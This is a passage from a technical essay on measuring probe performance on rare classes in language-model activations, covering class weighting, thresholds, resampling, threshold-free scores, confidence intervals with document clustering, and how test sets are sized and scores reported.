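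Differences in class frequency can be partly corrected for. Each direction on the Sokoban board covers about 5% of the squares and has an F1 of 0.87, while hallucination onsets in SmolLM2's text cover 2.4% of the tokens and have an F1 of 0.35. If onsets covered 5% of the tokens and the error rates stayed the same, their F1 would rise only to about 0.44, so class frequency explains little of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from the activations, the probes or the labels. The labels are a serious candidate because the game records which way the player moved, whereas annotators can disagree about the exact word at which a falsehood begins.

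Baselines differ even more than units. The random-guessing level in the hallucination study uses no information, the Sokoban baselines read one square or a 3×3 patch of the raw board, and the text search for news outlets nearly solves the task, so 10-point leads over these baselines are not comparable. The choice of baseline can also matter a lot within one task. Tenney and colleagues found that ELMo's activations beat its context-free word representations by 22 points of F1 at classifying the relation between two phrases. When they also gave the baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of that gap, leaving a lead of less than 7 points. They suggest that single words often reveal the relation, as "caused" does for cause and effect.

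Comparisons within a study are much safer, because the probe and the baseline are scored on the same items, labels and class mix. They are good evidence that the Sokoban network's activations contain more information about its future moves than a small patch of the board does, and that the news probe does worse than a text search on rare outlets. They are weaker evidence about why a class scores badly. In all of these studies the rare classes also differ from the common ones in other ways, such as the kind of word or the difficulty of labelling, and none of the comparisons changes only the size of a class.

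## Experiments with class weights, balanced samples and thresholds

Researchers can investigate why a rare class scores badly by keeping the tokens fixed and changing only each class's weight in training or the probability threshold for assigning its label. These changes can greatly raise recall on a rare class without adding any information to the activations, though they usually lower precision. Most published tests use classifiers trained for a task rather than probes.

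### Why the ordinary loss favours common classes

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probe's probabilities match the true share of each class among tokens with the same activations. By Bayes' rule, that share is

$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\pi_c\,p(h\mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(h\mid k)}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the prevalence of class $c$ and $p(h\mid c)$ is how common the activation $h$ is among its tokens. Since prevalence multiplies the evidence, a rare class gets the highest probability only if its activations are distinctive enough to outweigh its rarity.

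Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tokens (1%) belong to a class, and that some pattern in the activations appears in 60% of those tokens and 3% of the others. The pattern is then 20 times as common in the class as outside it. But it appears in 60 tokens of the class and 297 others, so a token with the pattern has a probability of 60/357, or 17%, of belonging to the class. A well-trained probe labels all 357 as something else, and its recall on the class is zero.

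### Class weights and what they do

Class weighting multiplies each token's term in the loss by a weight for its true class:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{y_i}\log P(y_i\mid h_i),\qquad w_c=\frac{N}{K\,N_c}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training tokens in class $c$ and $K$ is the number of classes. This choice of $w_c$ is the "balanced" setting in scikit-learn. For a training set with 900 "other" tokens, 80 names and 20 causes, the weights are 0.37, 4.17 and 16.7, so each class has a total weight of 333.

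With weights, the probability that minimises the loss becomes proportional to $w_c\,\pi_c\,p(h\mid c)$. The balanced weight is proportional to $1/\pi_c$, so the prevalences cancel and leave

$$P_{\text{bal}}(c\mid h)=\frac{p(h\mid c)}{\sum_k p(h\mid k)}$$

This is the probability that an unweighted probe would learn from a text in which all classes were equally common. In the example it is 20/21, or 95%, so the balanced probe gives the class label to all 357 tokens with the pattern:

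| | Unweighted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class, given the pattern | 17% | 95% |
| Recall on the class | 0% | 60% |
| Precision on the class | undefined | 17% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Both probes use the same pattern in the same activations, so a recall of zero may come from the decision rule and does not show that the information is missing.

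Lowering the unweighted probe's threshold from 50% to 1%, the prevalence of the class, would produce the same labels as the balanced weights. With more than two classes, the equivalent is to divide each probability by the prevalence of its class and pick the class with the largest result. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) found that this kind of thresholding improved the accuracy of image classifiers trained on unbalanced data in two of its benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The test images in both are spread about evenly over ten classes, which is why accuracy rose there but falls in the example above.

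Weights and thresholds are interchangeable only if the unweighted probabilities are accurate. A linear probe can rarely match the true probabilities everywhere, so weighting also changes which direction in the activations the probe uses. If a class has very few tokens, a large weight also makes the probe fit features specific to those tokens. This was a risk for the 17 "causality" training tokens in the narrative study, which used weights of about 150 to 1.

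### Balanced samples and distorted probabilities

Researchers can also balance the classes by discarding tokens of the common class (undersampling) or repeating tokens of the rare one (oversampling). If the example kept only 100 of its 9,900 other tokens, about 3 of them would have the pattern, and a token with the pattern would again have a 60/63, or 95%, probability of being in the class. *Class flipping for uplift modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect estimation* (2024) points out that weighting records can replace undersampling, and weighting keeps all the data.

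Either way, the probability is wrong for the original text, where only 17% of these tokens belong to the class. The error matters if someone uses the probe's output as a confidence level, for instance to decide which passages to read. It is easily corrected here by dividing the odds of 20 to 1 by 99, the factor by which undersampling shrank the common class. This gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17%.

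*Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites simulations in which logistic regression strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class after oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. SMOTE creates artificial examples on the line between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared these methods on five data sets with two kinds of tree-based classifier. The probabilities became steadily less accurate as oversampling increased. The correction above fixed the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because the artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

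The benefits of resampling are less certain. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on SMOTE and related methods. New variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in their own papers, but independent studies found that the gains shrink with strong classifiers and tuned thresholds. All this evidence comes from tabular data, not activations, so it applies to probes only by analogy. They also estimate that 37% of applications resampled the whole data set before splitting it. The same error in a probing study could put copies of one rare token in both the training and test sets.

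### Three experiments with trained classifiers

*Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (Li, 2026) compared eleven methods for judging students' engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration from ten-second webcam clips. A logistic regression with balanced class weights had the lowest macro F1, at 33% averaged over the four tasks. It found 62% of the clips that showed confusion and 62% of those that showed frustration, but it was right on only 38% of the clips without confusion and 41% of those without frustration. Its input was 40 numbers per clip, a small network's scores for four facial expressions in each of ten frames, so it resembles a probe but uses the network's outputs instead of the network's hidden activations.

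Li calls this over-correction, but macro recall is 50% for confusion and 52% for frustration, about what guessing would give. The 40 numbers evidently held almost nothing that this classifier could use, and weights can't make up for that. Without weights, the logistic regression would probably have labelled nearly every clip as showing no confusion, and macro recall would still have been about 50%. Li did not test an unweighted version and ran each method once. The study's highest average, 47.7% for Li's own method, looks like a mistake, because that method's scores on the four tasks average 39.6%.

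Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison. They trained three models to identify cell types from gene activity, using three data sets, six loss functions and three random seeds, or 162 runs in all. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was higher than macro F1, and macro F1 was higher than recall on the rare classes (those with under 5% of the training cells), in all nine combinations of model and data set. Weighting by inverse frequency had uneven effects. The scores here are averages over the three models:

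| Data set | Macro F1, unweighted | Macro F1, weighted | Rare-class recall, unweighted | Rare-class recall, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.596 | 0.687 |
| Zheng68K | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.610 | 0.634 |
| Pancreas | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.710 | 0.772 |

Another loss, logit adjustment, builds the class frequencies into the raw scores during training. It gave the highest rare-class recall on Zheng68K (0.685) but the lowest rare-class precision of the six losses overall. Its macro F1 was below that of plain cross-entropy on all three data sets.

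Dong and Zhong report that classes with fewer training cells gained more from a change of loss, with a correlation of −0.77 across 19 rare classes. This probably overstates the effect, because they defined the gain as the best F1 under any of the six losses minus the F1 under cross-entropy. Picking the best of six noisy scores inflates the gain most for the smallest classes.

Dong and Zhong's most useful result for probing concerns microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain. After training with cross-entropy, two of the three models never identified a microglial cell correctly, so their F1 on that class was 0. Dong and Zhong then trained class-balanced linear probes on those models' activations, and the probes reached F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.84. The activations therefore held information that the models' own classifiers didn't use. The probes had an easier test, because they were trained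 and tested on cells from the same group of patients, while the models had to label cells from patients they had not seen. This can't explain the whole gap, since one of the two models also reached an F1 between 0.84 and 0.87 when it was trained with class weights.

The same advantage weakens a second result. For two cell types, the probes beat the best trained classifier in all six comparisons (0.465 against 0.329 in one case). But the probes learned from the 34 and 82 cells of those types in the test set, while the classifiers had only 3 training cells of each type.

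In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained language models to flag calls to a Lebanese helpline for suicide risk. In one task, 30% of the calls were high-risk, and a model that flagged none of the 60 test calls had a macro F1 of 41%. In the other task, 52% of the calls were at risk, and models that flagged all or nearly all of the 75 test calls scored 34% to 37%. Ma and colleagues conclude that macro F1 doesn't show whether a model flags nobody or everybody, and they recommend also reporting recall on the positive class.

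Macro F1 is least useful for telling a probe that flags nothing from one that flags everything when the two classes are about equally common. Flagging nothing gives a macro F1 of $(1-\pi)/(2-\pi)$ and flagging everything gives $\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence of the positive class. For a class with 1% of the tokens, these are 0.50 and 0.01. The two failures are then easy to tell apart, but a score of 0.50 may look merely mediocre even though the probe never finds the class.

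### Training on equal classes, testing on the natural mix

Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, balanced their training data but left the test data in its natural proportions. They used probes that classify whole molecules rather than tokens to test whether models trained on written chemical formulas encode 78 molecular features, such as rings and acid groups. For each feature and layer, they trained a logistic regression on equal numbers of molecules with and without the feature, discarding the surplus, and scored it with macro F1. Early trials had shown that balancing substantially improved the scores.

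This design keeps a probe from ignoring a rare feature, and the natural test set still reveals its false alarms. However, scores for different features aren't comparable. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of the molecules with a feature and 90% of those without it. If half the test molecules have the feature, its macro F1 is 0.90. If only 1% have it, about the lowest prevalence Karnysheva and colleagues allowed, precision is only 8% and macro F1 is 0.55, barely above the 0.50 a probe would get by always answering "absent". Their main comparisons avoid this problem because they are between a trained and an untrained model on the same feature and the same test molecules.

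### How sampled negatives inflate a score

Balancing the test set as well can make a probe look far more specific than it is. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. It used probes limited to one or a few neurons to look for single neurons in language models that respond to one recognisable feature. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but in raw text less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

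The score was high because the tokens outside paper titles were a random sample, in which section titles rarely appear. Suppose a text of one million tokens has 1,000 tokens in paper titles and 1,100 in section titles, and a neuron is active on all 2,100 and nowhere else. A test set of the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random others would contain about one section-title token, so the neuron's F1 would be 0.999. On the whole text, its precision would be 48% and its F1 would be 0.65.

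The formula that adjusts precision for a new class mix would not fix this reliably, because it needs an accurate false-positive rate, which can't be estimated from a sample with one false positive. A better test adds negatives that resemble the class. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are only other people's names, the probe may detect anything political, and if they are random tokens, it may detect any person. For a probe of causal words, similar negatives would be words like "since" and "for" in their non-causal uses.

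### Scores without a threshold

Some scores, such as the AUROC and PR-AUC in the hallucination study, cover every possible threshold, so they don't require choosing one. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. With two classes, neither area changes when the threshold moves or when the probabilities are converted back to the original class mix, because the tokens keep the same ranking by score. Retraining with class weights can change both areas a little.

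Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used AUROC to check whether rebalancing the training data changed a model's ability to tell the classes apart or only moved its threshold. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, to decide whether an assistant in a group conversation should speak or stay silent. Speaking was right at about 13% of the decision points. Raising the share of "speak" examples in the training data from 13% to 38% and 50% lowered macro F1 on the natural test mix from 0.455 to 0.372 and 0.357. AUROC was 0.66 after training on the 50% mix, compared with 0.637 for the original model. They conclude that the extra examples moved the threshold without changing the model's ability to tell the classes apart. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the interval around 0.66 runs from 0.58 to 0.74. The original model also had a higher macro F1 (0.536) than the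 version trained on the natural mix, a difference that a change in class mix can't explain.

They also trained linear probes to predict the model's own decision from its activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664. This is well above 0.5, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it still needs baselines like this one. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. Some of that gain may come from the text of the reasoning, which the activations reflect by then and which the word-based classifier was not given.

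AUROC is misleading for rare tokens because it does not depend on the class mix. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.976 and its scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between their peaks gives a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 8%. A much stricter threshold gives a recall of 38% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Prevalence of the class | Precision, halfway threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
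|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 13% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 80% |

When the class makes up 1% of tokens, nine in ten of the tokens flagged at the halfway threshold are false positives. Balanced weights would produce this threshold. F1 on the class is 0.19 there and 0.52 at the strict threshold, although AUROC is 0.976 in both cases.

PR-AUC does reflect these false alarms, so it is usually more informative about a rare class within one test set. It can rank methods differently from macro F1. In the single-cell experiments, a loss called LDAM was one of the two best methods on macro F1 across the nine combinations, but it had the lowest PR-AUC on rare classes (0.690, against 0.712 for cross-entropy). However, PR-AUC is misleading for comparisons across test sets, because the same probe gets a lower value where the class is rarer. Balancing the classes in a test set raises PR-AUC for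 the same reason that sampling negatives raises F1.

Neither area describes the labels that a classifier assigns. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on the original Arabic transcripts and on English translations of them. The Arabic version ranked high-risk calls better, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.82. However, it flagged only 8 of the 18 high-risk test calls, while the English version flagged 13. A lower threshold might have let the Arabic version catch more of them. Researchers have to choose the threshold on separate validation data, because picking the best one on the test calls would inflate the result.

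## How uncertain a rare-class score is

A class score is a proportion, and a proportion calculated from a small count is imprecise. Each of the 18 high-risk calls in the Arabic helpline study accounts for 5.6 points of recall. In the *Pride and Prejudice* test set of Bei and colleagues, where the probe found 6 of the 8 "causality" tokens, each token accounts for 12.5 points. On unlimited text of the same kind, the probe might find half of these tokens or nearly all of them.

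### The interval around a single recall

A procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals should, over many repeated test sets, produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage. The textbook interval for a recall $R$ on $n$ tokens is $R\pm1.96\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. For 6 out of 8 tokens, this gives 0.75 ± 0.30, or 0.45 to 1.05, even though recall cannot exceed 1.

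The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every true recall $r$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error depends on $r$ instead of $R$. Solving $|R-r|\le z\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$ for $r$, with $z=1.96$, gives

$$\frac{R+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 6 out of 8, $z^2/n$ is 0.48. The centre is (0.75 + 0.24) / 1.48 = 0.67 and the margin is 0.26, so the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.93. The Wilson interval is also sensible at the extremes. If the probe had found all 8 causes, the Wilson interval would have run from 0.68 to 1.00, while the textbook interval would have shrunk to the single point 1.00.

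Simulations support using Wilson's interval for small classes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, generated 80,000 artificial test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval stayed close to its nominal coverage at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely (0.40 to 0.93 for 6 correct out of 8). André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, ran a similar test with 19 models on 12 image-classification tasks. Wilson's interval clearly outperformed resampling methods only below about 25 cases, but the rarest class in a probing study is often that small.

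Precision is also based on a small count. The probe used the label "causality" 12 times and was right 6 times, so the Wilson interval for its precision is 0.25 to 0.75. Wilson's formula doesn't apply to F1, which isn't a simple proportion. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing many plausible sets of values for the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN) and computing F1 for each. For "causality", where the reported F1 is 0.60, this gives a range of 0.33 to 0.78. The study's F1 for "space" is 0.59, well within that range, so we can't tell from these data which of the two categories the probe handles better.

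### The variance of macro recall

Macro recall is the mean of $K$ class recalls. If tokens are independent, the recalls are too, because each uses a different set of tokens. The variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{macro recall})=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_c\frac{R_c(1-R_c)}{n_c}$$

In the narrative test set, the "causality" term is 0.75 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.0234, and the five terms add up to 0.0321. Dividing that sum by 25 gives a variance of 0.00128, so the standard error is 0.036 and the margin is ±0.07. Accuracy on the same 1,527 tokens has a margin of ±0.01.

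| Class | Correct / support | Wilson interval for recall | Share of macro recall's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | 43 / 54 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 9% |
| space | 27 / 41 | 0.51 to 0.78 | 17% |
| causality | 6 / 8 | 0.41 to 0.93 | 73% |
| character | about 342 / 353 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.3% |
| others | about 1,024 / 1,071 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.1% |

The eight "causality" tokens, about 0.5% of the test set, account for 73% of the variance. Doubling the number of "others" tokens would leave the margin at ±0.07. Raising the number of "causality" tokens from 8 to 54, as many as "time" has, would cut it to ±0.04.

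The formula has the same weakness as the textbook interval, because it estimates each class's variance from the observed recall. If the probe had found all 8 causes, the "causality" term would have been zero and the margin would have fallen to ±0.04 with no additional data. André and colleagues found a related problem with resampling methods. Their intervals for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with around 50 cases, but intervals for balanced accuracy needed three times as many. Of the 23 models and tasks on which coverage for balanced accuracy failed badly, 18 had unbalanced test sets.

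### Why tokens from one document are not independent

These formulas treat tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document are related. The same words recur, and a probe tends to get two instances of "therefore" both right or both wrong. The author's style, the topic and the annotators' habits also change little within a document, so a debatable decision about how to label causal "for" affects every token it applies to. A second token from the same document therefore usually adds less information than a token from a new document.

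*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites the survey statistician Leslie Kish's measure of this loss, the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

For a class's recall, $m$ is the number of tokens of that class per document, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two such tokens in whether the probe labels them correctly. If $\rho$ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the earlier formulas hold. If $\rho$ is 1, each document counts as a single token.

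Suppose a test set has 200 causes, 20 from each of ten documents, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 tokens carry as much information as 69 independent ones. Margins grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9}$, or 1.7, so the margin for a recall of 0.75 widens from ±0.06 to ±0.10.

Clustering by document often matters more for accuracy than for a rare class's recall, because accuracy uses every token and so counts more tokens from each document. The narrative test set has about 305 tokens per chapter. If $\rho$ were only 0.02, the design effect for accuracy would be 7.1, and its margin would be ±0.03 instead of ±0.01. With the same $\rho$, the design effect for the recall of "causality", which has 1.6 test tokens per chapter, would be 1.01.

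Repeated words are a bigger problem for that class, since its 25 tokens are instances of only seven words. In a random test set of 8 of these tokens, each shares its word with 1.7 others on average. If $\rho$ between instances of the same word were 0.5, the 8 tokens would be equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones, and the Wilson interval would widen to 0.31 to 0.95.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on benchmarks for language models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, standard errors that accounted for shared passages were 3.05 times as large as those that ignored them. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. By Kish's formula, these ratios correspond to a $\rho$ of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These values vary widely, and the correlation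 between a probe's errors on tokens may fall outside their range, so researchers have to estimate $\rho$ from their own data.

### Intervals that group tokens by document

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) presents a method that needs no estimate of $\rho$ and works for most scores computed from a confusion matrix. The method treats a score as a function $g(p)$, where $p$ lists the share of all tokens in each cell of the matrix. For each cluster (here, a document), it takes the actual count in each cell minus the count expected from the overall shares. The spread of these differences between clusters shows how much $p$ would vary from one set of documents to another. The slope of $g$ then converts that variation into a standard error for the score.

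For the recall of one class, the calculation reduces to

$$\mathrm{SE}(R)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_d\,(t_d-R\,n_d)^2}$$

where document $d$ has $n_d$ tokens of the class and the probe labelled $t_d$ of them correctly. Suppose the ten documents with 20 causes each have 19, 18, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 11 and 9 correct. Overall recall is 150/200, or 0.75, so the expected number is 15 per document. The squared differences add up to 96, and the standard error is √96 / 200 = 0.049. Treating the tokens as independent would give 0.031.

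Hong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 50, 100 or 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations each. Within a cluster, either all pairs of observations were equally correlated or the correlation faded with distance, as it might between words in a text. They set the correlation to 0.5 or 0.8 and ran each simulation 2,000 times. At 0.8, the grouped intervals covered the true value 91% to 96% of the time. Naive intervals, which ignore clusters, covered it 17% to 45% of the time with equal correlation and 71% to 93% with fading correlation.

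They also tested 25 clusters and a positive class with a prevalence of 1%. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for F1 on the positive class, with equal correlation of 0.8, a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1:

| Prevalence | Clusters | Grouped interval | Naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 86% | 24% |
| 20% | 50 | 92% | 25% |
| 20% | 200 | 94% | 25% |
| 1% | 25 | 41% | 14% |
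| 1% | 50 | 59% | 16% |
| 1% | 200 | 80% | 19% |

The grouped interval is always better, but for the rare class it isn't reliable even with 200 clusters, or about 40,000 observations. When rare cases cluster this strongly, most clusters contain none and a few contain many, so a small sample can easily miss those few. With 25 clusters, the method's standard error averaged 5 points of F1, while the true standard error was 12.5. This is a severe test, because few texts are likely to have such high correlation between all their tokens. With fading correlation, coverage at 1% prevalence and 25 clusters was 92%.

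A small correlation can matter when clusters are large. For example, Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensors, and tested it on 25 people with several hundred observations each. Its macro F1 was 0.774, and they asked whether this was reliably above a benchmark of 0.755. The difference was highly significant with the naive standard error of 0.004 (p < 0.001), but not significant with the grouped standard error of 0.020 (p = 0.18). The design effect was over 20, which Kish's formula gives with a $\rho$ of only about 0.06.

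The method assumes that there are many independent documents, that no document is long enough to dominate, and that all documents share the same confusion-matrix probabilities. It also assumes that none of these probabilities is exactly zero and that the denominators in the score stay well away from zero. Rare classes strain most of these assumptions. The denominator of a rare class's recall is its share of the tokens, which is close to zero by definition, and cells in its row are often empty. A class like "causality" may also be much more common in essays than in dialogue, in which case the two kinds of document don't share the same probabilities. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, documents), and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

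### Resampling whole documents

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, and it keeps each document's tokens together if whole documents are drawn. From a test set of $D$ documents, a researcher draws $D$ at random with replacement, pools their tokens, and recomputes the confusion matrix and every class score. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values for each score form its interval. The probe does not need retraining, since its labels stay fixed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a bootstrap of this kind.

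The procedure can only resample the documents in the test set. Five chapters allow just 126 different resamples, all from the same novel. If only 3 of 10 documents contain a cause, about 3% of the resamples contain none, and their recall is undefined. If the probe found every cause in the test set, every resample with a cause has a recall of 1.00, so the interval again has zero width.

Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow for small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had correct coverage at every sample size. With few documents, that model is probably the safer choice, but its interval depends more on prior assumptions.

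### Splitting by document and by word type

An interval is useful only if the score measures the right thing. Assigning each document whole to the training or the test set removes the overlap that a random split of tokens leaves between the two, but a rare class may then end up almost entirely on one side. Rotating the documents helps, because each one serves as test data once while the probe trains on the rest. Rotating the five chapters would use all 25 causes as test tokens. If the probe found 19 of them, the Wilson interval would be 0.57 to 0.89, compared with 0.41 to 0.93 for 6 out of 8. That interval would still treat the tokens as independent.

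Splitting by document doesn't stop a probe from scoring by memorising words, since "therefore" appears in most documents. Preventing this also requires a type-disjoint split, in which no word in the test set occurs in the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, used such a split for its probes. Each probe counts one particular letter, so a word always has the same label, and a probe could memorise the answer for every word it had seen. With a type-disjoint split, a probe that relied on memorised answers would score at chance.

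To estimate how well the "causality" probe generalises to new words, one would hold out some of the seven words, including their non-causal uses. If "for" stayed in the training set only where it isn't causal, the probe would learn that "for" is never causal. Holding out "for" leaves 14 causes for training and 11 for testing, all of them "for". Holding out "because" and "since" leaves 5 for testing. Seven words are too few for a precise estimate, however they are split.

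A low score on new words also has more than one explanation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to penalising memorisation at all, because learning individual words is part of knowing a language. English has a limited number of causal connectives, and a model might well represent causality partly as a fact about each of them. A high score isn't conclusive either, because the activations for "consequently" probably resemble those for "therefore", and a probe could recognise the new word by this similarity without using the context. It is therefore best to report recall both on words the probe saw in training and on words it didn't.

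### Repeating over seeds and splits

Bei and colleagues used a single random seed, so their scores come from one split of the tokens. A different split would have put different causes among the 17 used for training and the 8 used for testing. For a logistic regression, the seed matters mainly through the split, because training has a single best solution. For a probe with a hidden layer, the seed also changes the starting weights, which can lead to a different probe. Training on several seeds and splits and reporting the spread of each class's recall shows how much the result depends on them. The intervals above don't include this variation, since they treat the trained probe as fixed.

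Repeating the split adds no new data, however, though it can easily appear to. Suppose the probe gets the same three-quarters of the 25 causes right whatever the split. Recall on 8 random test tokens would then vary between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Averaging 100 splits and dividing by √100 would suggest a standard error of 0.013. But the study still has only 25 causes, which would give a standard error of 0.087 even if they were independent. Miller similarly advises that when a language model is asked the same question several times, its scores should be averaged within each question before the standard error is computed across questions.

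### How many test tokens to label

Researchers can choose the size of a test set by working backwards from the margin they want on the rarest class. For a margin of $d$ on a recall expected to be about $R$, the textbook formula gives

$$n\approx\frac{z^2R(1-R)}{d^2}\times\text{design effect}$$

Dividing $n$ by the prevalence of the class gives the total number of tokens to label. For an expected recall of 0.75 and a prevalence of 0.5%, about that of "causality" in the narrative data:

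| Target margin | Class tokens, if independent | Class tokens, design effect 2.9 | All tokens to label, design effect 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 73 | 209 | 42,000 |
| ±0.05 | 289 | 836 | 167,000 |
| ±0.03 | 801 | 2,321 | 464,000 |

*Pride and Prejudice* has roughly 120,000 words, so a margin of ±0.05 would require more text than the whole novel. Without a reasonable guess at recall, it is safer to assume a recall of 0.5, which has the largest variance and needs a third more tokens than 0.75.

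Labelling only sentences that contain words like "because" and "since" takes less work than labelling everything. But this misses causes that the search terms don't cover, and those are probably harder to detect, so it may inflate recall.

Hong and colleagues give a similar formula for the number of clusters needed to test whether a score exceeds a benchmark, based on the variance in a pilot study. For an F1 score, the formula gave 71 clusters of 100 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement, and simulated tests of that size detected it 80.2% of the time. But the pilot in those simulations had 2,000 clusters, and a real one would be far smaller. In the activity-recognition example, the gap in macro F1 between two classifiers was 0.015 in a pilot with three people and 0.072 on the 25 test people.

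Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate how much data researchers need to tell two probes apart. They take the difference between the probes' scores in a pilot study and use a bound from learning theory to estimate how many training examples would make the comparison reliable. The recommended sizes gave a statistical power above 0.8 in their experiments. But those experiments used tasks with equally large classes, and the method does not set a margin of error for any single class's score. A researcher with one very rare class could use the recommended size and still have only a handful of test tokens for that class.

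Enlarging the test set does not correct for wrong labels. If annotators label one in ten non-causal uses of "for" as causal, the larger set will contain the same share of errors, and the interval will narrow around a recall that partly measures agreement with those errors.

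## How scores are reported in practice and what a full report contains

Existing surveys of classification research suggest that most researchers report one overall score and few explain why they chose it. None of these surveys has separate figures for probing papers.

### Surveys of metric choice

Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests. The organisers of each contest set a task, teams submit systems, and the overview paper explains the ranking. Only 10 of the papers (23.8%) gave a formula for the metric. In 31 (73.8%), the choice of metric was supported by no argument or only a stock phrase such as "As is standard". Another 14.3% gave a weak argument, typically that the labels are imbalanced, which is weak because macro recall, macro F1 and MCC all respond to imbalance, but in different ways. Opitz found a sensible argument in only about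 one paper in nine.

Macro F1 was the most common metric, and Opitz often couldn't tell which of its two formulas the organisers had used. At least one team was at a disadvantage because it trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from mean precision and mean recall.

An older survey, *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020), covers far more papers in less depth. It took 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark data sets from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from published papers. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the data sets, followed by precision at 16% and the F-measure, the family that includes F1, at 13%. The website listed only one metric for 77.2% of the data sets. Of the data sets with accuracy listed, 83.1% had no other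 metric listed.

These figures may overstate the problem, because the website's contributors could have copied one score from a paper that reported several. Some of the benchmarks also have equally large classes, which makes accuracy alone less misleading. The naming problems are less likely to be overstated. Contributors entered 812 metric names, which Blagec and colleagues reduced to 187 metrics, and F1 alone had 63 names. The researchers also found that authors used "macro", "micro" and "weighted" without a standard definition, and that some papers didn't make clear which metric they used.

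The closest equivalent for probing is a review by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues in *Holmes*, which presents a benchmark of what language models encode about grammar and meaning. They searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and analysed 274 that probe language models, 74% of which train classifiers on internal activations. They counted citations, aims, methods, tasks and models, but not metrics, so the share of probing papers that report per-class scores is unknown. The examples below show only that practice varies.

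### How the choice of metric changed a ranking

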